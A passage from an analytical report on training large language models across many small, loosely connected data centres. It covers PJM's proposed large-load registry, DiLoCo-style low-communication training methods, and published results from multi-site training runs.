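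Under this definition, three 20-megawatt data centres on neighbouring plots with the same owner would count as a single large load of 60 megawatts. They would be listed in a new registry, which state regulators, utilities and FERC could consult. Under the plan, new large loads that had not paid for enough new generating capacity would also have been among the first to cut their power use in a shortage.

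FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October 2026, finding that the rules on cutting power intruded on the authority of the states and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The registry may have survived, because PJM will still change how it tracks very large users even though FERC blocked the most controversial parts of the plan (Breslin, 2026, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). It is too early, though, to treat the one-mile definition as a rule in force.

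In November, PJM filed another proposal with FERC, to study requests from large users and new power stations together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Some developers currently wait up to a decade for a grid connection, and that delay is much of the reason for building beside substations. If large campuses could connect sooner, small sites would lose part of their appeal.

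Even in full force, the one-mile definition would cover a campus divided into smaller sites but miss most fleets. EPRI's partners want to use the few megawatts available at each of many substations, so their sites will usually be more than a mile apart. If all 25 sites were in PJM's region and drew 20 megawatts each, they would use 500 megawatts in total, but none would count as a large load. The definition also depends on who is affiliated with whom, so a developer that rented chips from 25 unrelated owners would probably not appear in the registry. PJM designed the registry to forecast electricity demand and had no need to ask whose models the chips were running.

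## How can one model be trained across sites joined by slow links?

Sites with ordinary internet connections can train one model together if they exchange updates rarely and keep each update small. Most of the methods for this come from Google, which has been developing them since 2023. In its experiments, training models of up to about 10 billion parameters across a few sites caused little loss of quality. Estimates for dozens of sites, or for the largest models, are based on simulations and on curves fitted to smaller runs.

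### Exchanging an update at every step

In ordinary data-parallel training, each site calculates a gradient, a long list of numbers representing changes to the model's parameters. After every batch, the sites exchange and average their gradients, which keeps their copies of the model identical.

For a model with 32 billion parameters, a gradient with 16 bits per parameter is 512 gigabits. With two sites, sending it takes about 20 seconds at 25 gigabits per second and about 85 minutes at 100 megabits per second. If n sites pass the data around a ring, each has to send 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradient, so with eight sites the time at 25 gigabits per second rises to about 36 seconds.

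The computing takes far less time than the exchange. Training needs about six operations per parameter per token, or roughly 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token for this model. Suppose eight 5-megawatt sites, each with 3,500 H100s, share a batch of 63 million tokens, the size used to train DeepSeek-V3. If the chips reach 40% of their peak speed, each site finishes its part in about 1.1 seconds. It then waits 36 seconds for the exchange, even with a 25-gigabit link, so its chips are idle 97% of the time.

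Training across sites is much easier for companies with their own fibre. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulates a 1,000-kilometre fibre link on which a single wavelength of light carries 52 billion 16-bit values per second. At that rate, sending the whole gradient would take 0.6 seconds. Operators who rent ordinary connections have to reduce the traffic.

### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed that each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". They adapted the idea from federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and share only the resulting changes to the model. One round of DiLoCo has four stages:

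1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each site m trains for H steps on its own data and ends with its own parameters, θ_m. These are the inner steps. They use AdamW, the standard optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes) for language models.
3. The M sites calculate how far each has moved and average the differences:

   Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

4. They use this average for a single outer step, and all start the next round from the result:

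   v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

   θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

The outer learning rate, η, sets the size of the outer step. The momentum, v, is a running total of earlier differences in which older ones gradually count for less. The factor μ, usually 0.9, controls how quickly their weight shrinks.

Suppose a parameter starts a round at 1.00, and one site moves it to 0.90 and another to 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Simply averaging the two copies would set the parameter to 0.92, while DiLoCo with η = 0.4 sets it to about 0.94 in the first round. If later rounds keep producing the same average difference, momentum builds up until each outer step is 0.32, four times that average. If the averages from later rounds have opposite signs, they largely cancel out. Douillard and colleagues tried plain averaging for the outer step and found it worked poorly.

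The main test of DiLoCo used a model with 150 million parameters, trained across eight sites with 500 inner steps between exchanges. The test measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, against 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same amount of compute and 500 times as much communication. Increasing the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

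Adding sites helped much less. With 64 copies instead of eight, the run used eight times as much compute, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. This may be partly because a model this small gains little from larger batches, whatever the training method.

### Making each update smaller

A site can also send its changes at lower precision. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) sent each value in 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its rough size. Each site still used 32 bits to train and to add up the values it received. The researchers found no loss of quality in models of up to a billion parameters.

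Simple rounding seems to stop working below 4 bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) tested it on a model with 2 billion parameters. Compared with using 16 bits, rounding to 4 bits raised the model's loss (its prediction error on unseen text) by 0.09%, rounding to 2 bits by 32% and rounding to 1 bit by 83%.

With 4-bit values, an update for the 32-billion-parameter model shrinks from 512 gigabits to 128. If the sites also take 100 inner steps between updates, they send updates a hundredth as often, and total traffic falls by a factor of 400.

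| Link speed | One 16-bit update | One 4-bit update | 4-bit update, averaged over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.05 seconds per step |
| 1 gigabit per second | 8.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.3 seconds per step |
| 100 megabits per second | 85 minutes | 21 minutes | 13 seconds per step |

The 5-megawatt sites in the example above need about 108 seconds for 100 steps. A 25-gigabit link adds only a few seconds. At 100 megabits per second, however, the chips would still be idle more than 90% of the time. A site with fewer chips would take longer to complete 100 steps, so it could use a slower link.

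A site can reduce the data further by sending only its largest changes. The largest 1% would be 320 million values. Each needs 4 bits for the value and up to 35 bits to identify its parameter, or about 12.5 gigabits in total. Sending that takes about two minutes at 100 megabits per second. But Douillard and colleagues found in 2025 that setting some of the changes to zero harmed the model significantly more than lowering their precision did, especially when they picked those changes at random.

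Error feedback is a common way to limit this harm. Each site keeps a record, e, of what it has left out so far and adds it to its next update before compressing:

sent = compress(Δ_m + e_old)

e_new = Δ_m + e_old − sent

Here Δ_m is the site's own difference, θ_old − θ_m. Suppose a parameter changes by 0.3 in every round, and the site sends only changes larger than 1. The site would never send this change without error feedback, but with it, the record reaches 1.2 in the fourth round and the site sends the whole amount.

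Small errors can also build up if different computers apply different versions of an update. In one of Reddy's simulations, a central hub applied exact updates to its copy of a tiny network of 22,000 parameters, while the sites received rounded ones. When the updates were rounded to 4-bit values, the loss was 1.8% higher than with a perfect link after 40 rounds and 86% higher after 640. The difference disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded update as the sites. The percentages probably don't carry over to language models, but errors could build up this way in a model of any size.

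DiLoCoX, a variant described in the newsletter Import AI (2025), combines several of these savings. It compresses the data, runs training steps locally between exchanges, and sends data while the chips keep working. Its developers report training a 107-billion-parameter model over 1-gigabit-per-second links 357 times faster than with ordinary exchanges.

### Streaming DiLoCo

The original DiLoCo exchanges data rarely, but each exchange sends the whole model in one burst while every chip waits. Streaming DiLoCo, from the 2025 paper that introduced the 4-bit updates, spreads this traffic over time.

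It divides the model's layers into fragments, usually of three layers each, and exchanges them at different times. Each fragment still goes through H inner steps between its exchanges. In a model with 24 layers, this reduces peak traffic by a factor of eight.

The sites also keep training while a fragment is being sent. When the averaged version arrives a few steps later, each site mixes it with its own, more recent version, typically half and half. Douillard and colleagues found that a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, but they recommend a delay of no more than five steps.

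In the 32-billion-parameter example, eight sites could divide the model into 20 fragments and start sending a new one every five steps. Allowing for the ring, each site would send 224 gigabits every 108 seconds. A steady link of about 2 gigabits per second would be enough to keep the chips from waiting.

The largest test of the full method trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. Data-parallel training exchanged 4,418 terabytes, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. Both models finished with a loss of 2.45. Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two of three standard tests and about two points lower on the third, a set of school science questions. By the paper's calculation, the run would take just under nine hours over a 1-gigabit link with Streaming DiLoCo, against 46 days with data-parallel training. Like most of the paper's experiments, though, this one used only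 two copies of the model.

Dividing the model into fragments may also keep training stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested sending updates during training without dividing the model. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way failed after about 900 steps, or after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper.

For larger models there are only simulations of how busy the chips would be. Douillard and colleagues estimate that a 100-billion-parameter model would need 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep chips computing 95% of the time, about the same as a 1-billion-parameter model. The two need similar bandwidth because the larger model also takes longer over each step, which leaves more time to send data. Data-parallel training would need about 300 gigabits per second.

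### When a site can't hold the whole model

All versions of DiLoCo require each site to hold a complete copy of the model. AdamW stores three 32-bit numbers (12 bytes) per parameter, and DiLoCo's outer step adds two more, for a total of 20 bytes. The 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs 640 gigabytes instead of 384, which would fill the memory of eight H100s before counting gradients and intermediate results. Streaming DiLoCo needs only one fragment of the additional data at a time, so it can keep most of that data in the servers' ordinary memory. For a 100-billion-parameter model, this reduces the extra chip memory from 66% to about 2%.

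Memory is not a serious limit for sites of several megawatts. The 3,500 H100s at a 5-megawatt site have 280 terabytes of memory in total, enough for about 14 trillion parameters at 20 bytes each. Memory is a tighter limit for Span's cabinets, which are designed for the sides of houses. Each has 16 chips with about 1.5 terabytes in total, so it could hold at most about 77 billion parameters, and fewer in practice.

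Several sites can together hold a larger model by dividing its layers among them, a method called pipeline parallelism. The first site runs a batch through the first group of layers and sends the results to the second site, which runs the next group, and so on. Corrections then travel back from the last site to the first. To keep every site busy, the operator splits the batch into small pieces, so that the first site can start on a new piece while the second works on the previous one.

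A pipeline solves the memory problem but creates much more traffic than DiLoCo. If each layer produces 5,120 numbers per token, a site passes on about 82 kilobits per token at 16 bits. Training on a trillion tokens would then send about 10,000 terabytes each way between neighbouring sites. With 100 inner steps, 4-bit values and batches of 63 million tokens, DiLoCo would need less than 5 terabytes per site for the same training. A pipeline also stops if one site fails, unless another site holds the same layers and can take over.

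A fleet could combine the two methods by dividing its sites into small groups with fast links inside each group. Each group would hold one copy of the model, split across its sites as a pipeline, and would exchange DiLoCo updates with the other groups over slower links.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to scatter

After training a model on text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as maths problems or programming exercises, and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

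Generating the attempts is a form of inference, so it is easy to divide among sites. Each site runs its own copy of the model and sends its attempts to a central cluster, which calculates the updates and sends out new parameters. The sites need much less memory than in DiLoCo, because they don't store the optimiser's data. At 16 bits per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes instead of 640.

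The traffic to the centre is small too. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, plus another 40 if the site also reports the probability its model assigned to each token. A link of 100 megabits per second could carry more than 150 such attempts per second.

Sending new parameters to the sites is harder, since each full set is 512 gigabits. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, a site continues generating attempts with its old copy while the new one arrives, so some attempts come from a slightly outdated model. The centre can correct for this by weighting each attempt by how probable it is under the new model compared with the old one. It can also discard attempts that are too old. A new copy takes 20 seconds to arrive at 25 gigabits per second, but 85 minutes at 100 megabits per second, by which time the centre may have made many more updates.

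Generating a token takes only about a third as many operations as training on it. But chips generate text inefficiently because they produce it one token at a time, so generating the attempts can still take up most of the chip time. A fleet built for inference could do this with little change to its hardware, but it would still need a central cluster for the updates and a model already trained on text.

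### Decoupled DiLoCo

The original and streaming versions of DiLoCo require every site to take part in every exchange, so if one site loses power or has slower chips, the others have to wait. This would be a serious problem for a fleet whose sites must cut their power use when the local grid is short of capacity.

In April 2026 Google published Decoupled DiLoCo, which removes most of this waiting. Each group of chips, called a "learner", sends fragments of its model to a central program, the "syncer", which runs on ordinary processors. The syncer can proceed as soon as one learner has sent its fragment, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It then averages the fragments, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, takes the outer step and sends back the result. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current model from another learner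 and rejoins.

The team also changed how the syncer combines updates. Different learners tend to change the model in almost unrelated directions, so an ordinary average is much smaller than the individual updates, about a quarter of their size with 16 learners. The syncer instead averages size and direction separately, which avoids this shrinkage. In a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5.

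To test how well the system handles failures, the team simulated large numbers of chips that each fail once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds. The table shows the share of chip time spent on useful training. "Elastic" training is a version of data parallelism that can continue with fewer chips after a short pause.

| Simulated chips | Data-parallel | Elastic data-parallel | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners |
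|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The failures and chip counts are simulated, but the team trained real models with the same pattern of interruptions. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, with failures at the rate simulated for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests. Data-parallel training without failures scored 70.1 and 58.7.

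Twenty-five small sites with 3,500 chips each would have 87,500 chips in total, so individual failures would disrupt training less than in any row of the table. They would benefit more from being able to keep training when a whole site drops out.

The system also works with mixed hardware. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two types of Google's TPU chips. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added further random differences in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it waited for only one, that share rose to 100%, but the average text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Adding the short waiting period raised the score to 55.3 without leaving any chips idle.

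Another experiment added spare chips for part of the run, as a fleet might do at night. The run used 16 learners instead of the usual four for half of its computing work, and finished in 62% of the usual time with similar scores. Data-parallel training with the same extra chips took 80% of its usual time, because it had to stop and reorganise whenever chips joined.

The most realistic test for a fleet used eight learners in different parts of the United States to train a 12-billion-parameter model. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's summary of the work (Douillard, 2026), puts the connection speed at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one data centre, and more than 20 times faster than data-parallel training over the same connections. The team concedes that the comparison with data-parallel training is somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a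 large run of that kind would reserve more bandwidth. The published results for this run cover only its speed, and the quality scores come from other models.

Google's headline bandwidth figures are simulated. To keep the chips busy 95% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres with one-second training steps, data-parallel training would need 198 gigabits per second, and Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates would need 0.84.

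### How much quality is lost with more copies?

In all these methods the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has gained. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as a trade-off for communicating less.

The most systematic measurements come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of nine sizes with data parallelism and with DiLoCo at 30 inner steps, using the same number of tokens for both methods. The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to data-parallel training for five of the sizes. Positive numbers mean DiLoCo did worse.

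| Copies | 35 million parameters | 550 million | 2.4 billion | 4 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1% | −0.3% | −0.4% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| 2 | +0.7% | +0.2% | −0.1% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.7% | +0.3% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.7% | +1.1% | not tested | not tested |

Using more copies of the model makes the result worse, though less so for larger models. DiLoCo with a single copy does slightly better than data-parallel training, because the occasional outer step helps even when there is nothing to average. A developer with one large cluster could also use single-copy DiLoCo, so the performance lost by spreading training across sites is slightly larger than the table suggests.

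Even these small differences in loss take a lot of compute to make up, because loss falls slowly as models grow. In Charles and colleagues' data-parallel runs, loss was roughly proportional to the number of parameters to the power of −0.095. They gave larger models proportionally more tokens, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. By that relationship, making up the 1.1% gap for eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model takes about 25% more compute. Their training efficiency was therefore about 80%, meaning that a single cluster could have reached the same quality with about 80% of the compute. The efficiency was about 45% for eight copies of the smallest model and about 94% for four copies of the largest.

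Charles and colleagues also fitted curves to the results up to 2.4 billion parameters to predict the results for larger models. By these curves, four copies should have matched data-parallel training at about 4 billion parameters and been 0.35% ahead at 10 billion. In actual runs, four copies were still 0.3% behind at both sizes. The researchers chose the settings for those runs by formula instead of searching for the best ones, which may explain the difference. They describe the predicted losses as accurate to within a few percent, but an error of that size would be much larger than the gap between the methods.

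The curves are even less certain for larger numbers of copies. The eight-copy curve meets the data-parallel curve at about 10 billion parameters. But Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all the DiLoCo results, in which each doubling of the number of copies raises the loss by 0.8% at any model size. Under that formula, 64 copies would have a loss about 5% higher than one copy.

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team's experiments give some evidence that larger models can be trained as eight copies. At 9 billion parameters, the team's method averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, while data-parallel training averaged 67.8 and 56.2. The method also trailed on image tests by 0.8 points at 2 billion parameters and by 2.1 points at 5 billion. Longer training seemed to help, as a 2-billion-parameter model was slightly behind after 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead after 1.3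 trillion. Scores for a model of that size fell a little with 16 copies.

Not everyone has matched data-parallel training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that its variant produced a worse model, according to the Decoupled DiLoCo Team. Differences in tuning might explain some of the disagreement. *DistP* (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, 2026) presents rules for carrying settings over from small models to larger ones. For a model with 823 million parameters, these rules gave an 8.1% lower loss than the standard approach, a far larger difference than any in the table above. The paper also found that when the outer step uses momentum, as DiLoCo's does, changing the batch size or the number of inner steps can require retuning both learning rates, which would be expensive for a large model.

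The bandwidth estimates for the largest models also come from simulations. Charles and colleagues estimate that, at 16-bit precision and without Streaming DiLoCo's improvements, training a 405-billion-parameter model with 100 inner steps would need 2 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time and 34 to keep them busy 95% of the time. For the larger DeepSeek-V3, the figures are 4.3 and 72 gigabits per second.

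A fleet of 25 sites with one copy of the model each would have more copies than Google used in any of its experiments with models of a billion parameters or more. The operator could reduce the number by linking neighbouring sites into groups that share a copy, but would then need faster connections within each group.

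## How well have training runs across separate sites worked?

Developers outside Google have trained working models across separate sites, including one with 72 billion parameters over internet connections. That model scores about as well as similar models trained on single clusters. However, few of these runs were compared with the same model trained on the same data in one place, and two recent runs that were got opposite results. The runs with the most sites had very little hardware at each, often a single server, so they only partly resemble a fleet of small data centres.

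### Early runs over the internet

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers used DiLoCo and exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each INTELLECT-1 round took about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of exchanging updates, so the chips were idle 18% of the time.

Lidin and colleagues also compared INTELLECT-1 with Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a slightly smaller model that was trained on a single cluster and used about 40% more training compute. INTELLECT-1 scored lower on all seven tests. The gap was 0.3 points on a set of hard science questions and 9 points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The two models learned from different data, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from training across separate sites.

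In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 by using reinforcement learning to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Contributors' machines mainly generated attempts at tasks, which is much easier to spread across sites than training a model from scratch.

Training Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 1.2 trillion tokens took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about five times as much as INTELLECT-1. But the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests. On MMLU it got 24.2%, about what guessing would give on questions with four choices. The project used a different training method, which exchanges compressed updates at every step, but its data also differed, so the method may not be the cause of the low scores.

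### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, from the company Covenant AI and the Canadian research institute Mila, was the largest run of this kind when its developers published it in March 2026. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join and earn rewards through a blockchain network. At least 70 participants contributed at some point.

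The peers trained alone for 30 steps (20 minutes) between exchanges. Each then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits, and used error feedback to carry the rest forward. This made each update 146 times smaller than a full 32-bit update. Google found that simple rounding to 2 bits badly damaged a model, so the error feedback was probably essential.

An exchange took 70 seconds on average, which left the chips computing about 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give the connection speeds as at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but those speeds are too slow for a 70-second exchange. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 16 gigabits, and each of the 20 peers has to download 19 of them. That would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second but about 75 seconds at 500 megabytes per second, so "megabits" may be a mistake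 for "megabytes". If so, the peers needed about 4 gigabits per second, about the same as in Google's test across the United States.

The 94.5% figure also leaves out two losses. In the 20 minutes set aside for computing, a peer processed about 11.8 million tokens, about a fifth of what eight B200s could process at peak speed. The run also kept more peers active than it needed, so that others could step in when one dropped out. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the run used 16.9 of them, so nearly a third of the submitted work went unused. A company that controls its own sites could avoid much of this waste, because part of the surplus protected the run against strangers who might copy others' work or send bad updates.

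Covenant-72B had no single-cluster version to compare it with. The closest match is K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that the LLM360 project trained in one cluster with about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B scored higher than K2 on three of the seven tests and lower on four, and their averages were almost the same, at 69.6 for Covenant-72B and 69.3 for K2. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained with about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, averaged 71.3.

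These scores rule out a failure as severe as Consilience's, but they can't measure a moderate loss of efficiency. LLaMA-2-70B had over 50% more compute than K2 and scored only two points higher, so better data could easily hide the loss of a third of a run's compute. Lidin and colleagues think differences in data and training recipe explain most of the tests on which their model did worse, but those differences could also explain the tests on which it did better. After further training on example conversations, for instance, it beat K2's chat version on competition mathematics (26.3 to 19.1) but lost on much easier school mathematics (63.9 to 79.0).

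### Core Automation's two clusters

Core Automation's run, which the company reported in November 2026, is a cleaner test of quality because it had a baseline. The company trained a model with roughly 32 billion parameters on two clusters of different types, one in the United States and one in Asia, about 9,000 miles apart. Lorica reports that the connection ran at 25 gigabits per second and that the clusters exchanged updates less often than in standard training.

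The scattered run finished with an error about 1% lower than standard training, measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. If the relationship between error and compute in Google's smaller models also holds at this size, standard training would need about 24% more compute to match that result.

Such a large advantage needs explaining, because splitting a run between two sites doesn't give the model anything more to learn from. Part of it may come from DiLoCo's outer step, which slightly improved Google's models even with a single copy. Differences in tuning could account for the rest. A developer with one large cluster could probably get the same improvement without a second site, so the result is good evidence that two sites can match one but weaker evidence that they can beat it.

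This result also fits Google's earlier measurements, in which training with two copies of the model did slightly better than data-parallel training at 2.4 billion parameters and above. The method should therefore work well with two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model.

Distance hardly mattered, because light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel 9,000 miles through fibre, while sending a full 16-bit update for this model takes 20 seconds at 25 gigabits per second. Sites on different continents are no harder to combine than sites in neighbouring towns, provided the connection is equally fast.

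### The three-supercomputer experiment

Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, got a much worse result. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model across three public supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometres apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee. Academic researchers usually receive small amounts of time on several such machines, and the team wanted to combine these into one run.

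The machines are among the most powerful in the world, but the experiment used only a tiny part of each: four H100s on Snellius and four AMD MI250X cards on each of the other two. The model trained for 20,000 steps on about 4 billion tokens, which takes roughly 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, over 30,000 times less than Covenant-72B used.

| Training run | Perplexity | Loss compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
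| Snellius alone (baseline) | 28.2 | – |
| Snellius alone, higher learning rate | 24.5 | 4% lower |
| Snellius and LUMI | 37.5 | 9% higher |
| All three | 34.7 | 6% higher |

Splitting the run between sites also made it slower. Snellius alone finished in 5 hours and 41 minutes, while Snellius and LUMI together took 19 hours and 48 minutes. The faster site spent some of that time waiting for the slower one. When both had the same amount of work, the faster site finished 127 seconds early and was idle for 75% of the computing phase. Giving it more work per step cut its idle time to 8%.

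Exchanges took up much of the rest. In a separate test with two groups of chips at LUMI, sending data and saving progress took about 110 seconds per round. That was 32% of the total time with 100 steps between exchanges, and 5.7% with 1,000. Palanciyan and colleagues measured only the speed at these longer intervals, and warn that the copies would drift further apart. Sending the 1.4-gigabyte model both ways took about 95 seconds in total, or only a quarter of a gigabit per second. Some of the delay came from the software, which sent the model in 310 pieces. Sending it as one file saved 14 seconds per round.

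### Why did the two tests disagree?

Lorica warns against comparing the two experiments directly, since they used different models and methods. The most obvious difference is that Core Automation's model had over 50 times as many parameters, and Google found that splitting a run harms small models more than large ones.

But model size can't explain most of the gap. In Google's experiments with similarly small models (550 million parameters), loss rose by only 0.2% with two copies and 0.7% with four. Palanciyan and colleagues saw increases of 9% with two sites and 6% with three, so something else in their experiment must have made a large difference.

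The learning rate is one possible explanation for the gap. All the runs used the same rate except the additional Snellius run, in which a higher rate lowered the loss by 4%, so the original rate was too low even for ordinary training. Google searched for good settings separately for each number of copies, at least for its smaller models. Palanciyan and colleagues did not try the higher rate on the scattered runs, where it might have narrowed the gap or left it unchanged.

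The run was also short. The sites exchanged updates only about 200 times, and the model was trained on around seven tokens per parameter, against 15 for Covenant-72B. Google found that scattered training compared better with data-parallel training in longer runs. LUMI and Frontier dropped out of the three-site run before the end and Snellius finished alone, which may be why three sites appeared to do better than two.

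Palanciyan and colleagues point to the design of their comparison, which gave the scattered and centralised runs the same number of tokens, number of steps and total batch size. Earlier studies often matched only the tokens. A site that uses smaller batches can then take more steps on the same data, and models usually learn more per token from small batches. A single cluster could use small batches too, but it would have trouble keeping thousands of chips busy with them.

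*Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) cites Photon, a 2024 system for training across scattered sites, as evidence that loosely connected computers can match a single cluster and sometimes do better. Palanciyan and colleagues object that Photon's sites took about eight times as many steps as the baseline and used higher learning rates. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) matched the number of steps in experiments that trained on the same data several times, and found that DiLoCo did not consistently improve the loss.

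This objection explains why a scattered run might have no advantage, but not why it would do worse by 6% or 9%. The more likely reasons are the untuned settings and the short training. Palanciyan and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept at one small scale. Their result therefore does little to undermine Core Automation's, but it shows how badly an untuned scattered run can go.

### Sites with fast, dedicated links

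Companies with better networks can split a training run across sites without DiLoCo. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Each had about 1,500 NVIDIA chips, and together they ran at over 96% of the speed of a single site with the same total. NVIDIA sells the chips and networking, and its test measured speed without comparing the quality of the models. If the chips were H100s, each data centre would have needed only about 2 megawatts, as much as a small site, but the connection between them was probably much better than small sites would have.

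Google has used the same approach for its main models. According to *multicluster training*, Google trained Gemini on groups of 4,096 TPU chips in several data centres. Each group held one copy of the model, and the groups stayed synchronised throughout. Meta is doing something similar within one region, using dedicated connections to join the buildings of its Prometheus cluster across more than 100 kilometres.

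| Run | Sites | Connection | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Internet | 10 billion parameters, 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 18% of time lost to exchanges; below LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | Up to 20 at a time, most with 8 B200s | Internet | 72 billion, 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.5% of time lost; similar average score to K2 |
| Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo, April 2026 | 4 regions of the United States | 2–5 gigabits per second | 12 billion | About as fast as one data centre; no quality results |
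| Palanciyan and colleagues, October 2026 | 3, with one server each | About 0.25 gigabits per second in practice | 0.6 billion, 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP | 32% of time lost with 100 steps between exchanges; loss 6% higher |
| Core Automation, November 2026 | 2 clusters | 25 gigabits per second | About 32 billion | Error about 1% lower |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 test | 2, with about 1,500 chips each | 1,000 kilometres apart | 340 billion | Under 4% of speed lost; no quality comparison |

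### From two sites to a hundred

Core Automation and NVIDIA each used two sites, so their success is little evidence of how much averaging many copies of a model reduces training efficiency. The best evidence is Covenant-72B, which used about 17 copies. Charles and colleagues' formula adds 0.8% to a model's loss for each doubling of the copies. By that formula, 17 copies raise the loss by about 3.3%, and a single cluster could have reached the same quality with about half the compute. To match a run with 100 copies, a single cluster would need only about a third of the compute. The formula comes from much smaller models with at most eight copies, so these figures may be too pessimistic. Covenant-72B's test scores are encouraging, but they don't rule out that a single cluster could have done as well with half the compute.

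Each site also had far less hardware than a site in a fleet would. If each of Covenant-72B's active peers had only the required eight chips, they had about 500 H100-equivalents in total, a seventh of what a single 5-megawatt site can hold.

Larger sites need faster connections because they finish their steps sooner. Suppose 20 sites, each with 3,500 H100s, together trained the same 72-billion-parameter model in batches of 63 million tokens. At 40% of peak speed, they would finish the 30 steps between exchanges in about 29 seconds. If each exchange still took 70 seconds and the chips waited for it, they would be idle about 70% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Covenant-72B. The operator could reduce the idle time by exchanging updates less often, sending them while the chips keep working, or paying for faster links.

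Covenant-72B's way of sharing updates would also become a problem with more sites, because every peer downloads every other peer's update. With 100 sites, each would have to download about 1,560 gigabits per round, which takes six and a half minutes at 4 gigabits per second. A central program like the syncer in Decoupled DiLoCo would keep each site's traffic about constant, but the centre would need a very fast connection.

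*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) gives a more optimistic estimate for large numbers of sites. It simulates the extra compute a scattered run needs, and finds that the extra is trivial unless there are many sites with little memory and slow connections. A fleet of 5-megawatt sites would have plenty of memory, so by this estimate bandwidth shouldn't be a serious problem. Span's cabinets beside houses are much closer to the unfavourable case. The paper notes that nobody knows the overhead at the scale of the largest models.

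*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes practical obstacles to training across institutions: unreliable networks, firewalls, mixed chips and incompatible software. Palanciyan and colleagues ran into several of these. Frontier's chips could connect to outside networks only through a proxy server that cut off long connections, so the team had to rewrite the exchange as short requests. Each supercomputer also had its own job queue, and none could start a job on demand. An operator that owns all its sites could give them the same software and network rules, but one that rents from 25 different owners might face much the same problems.

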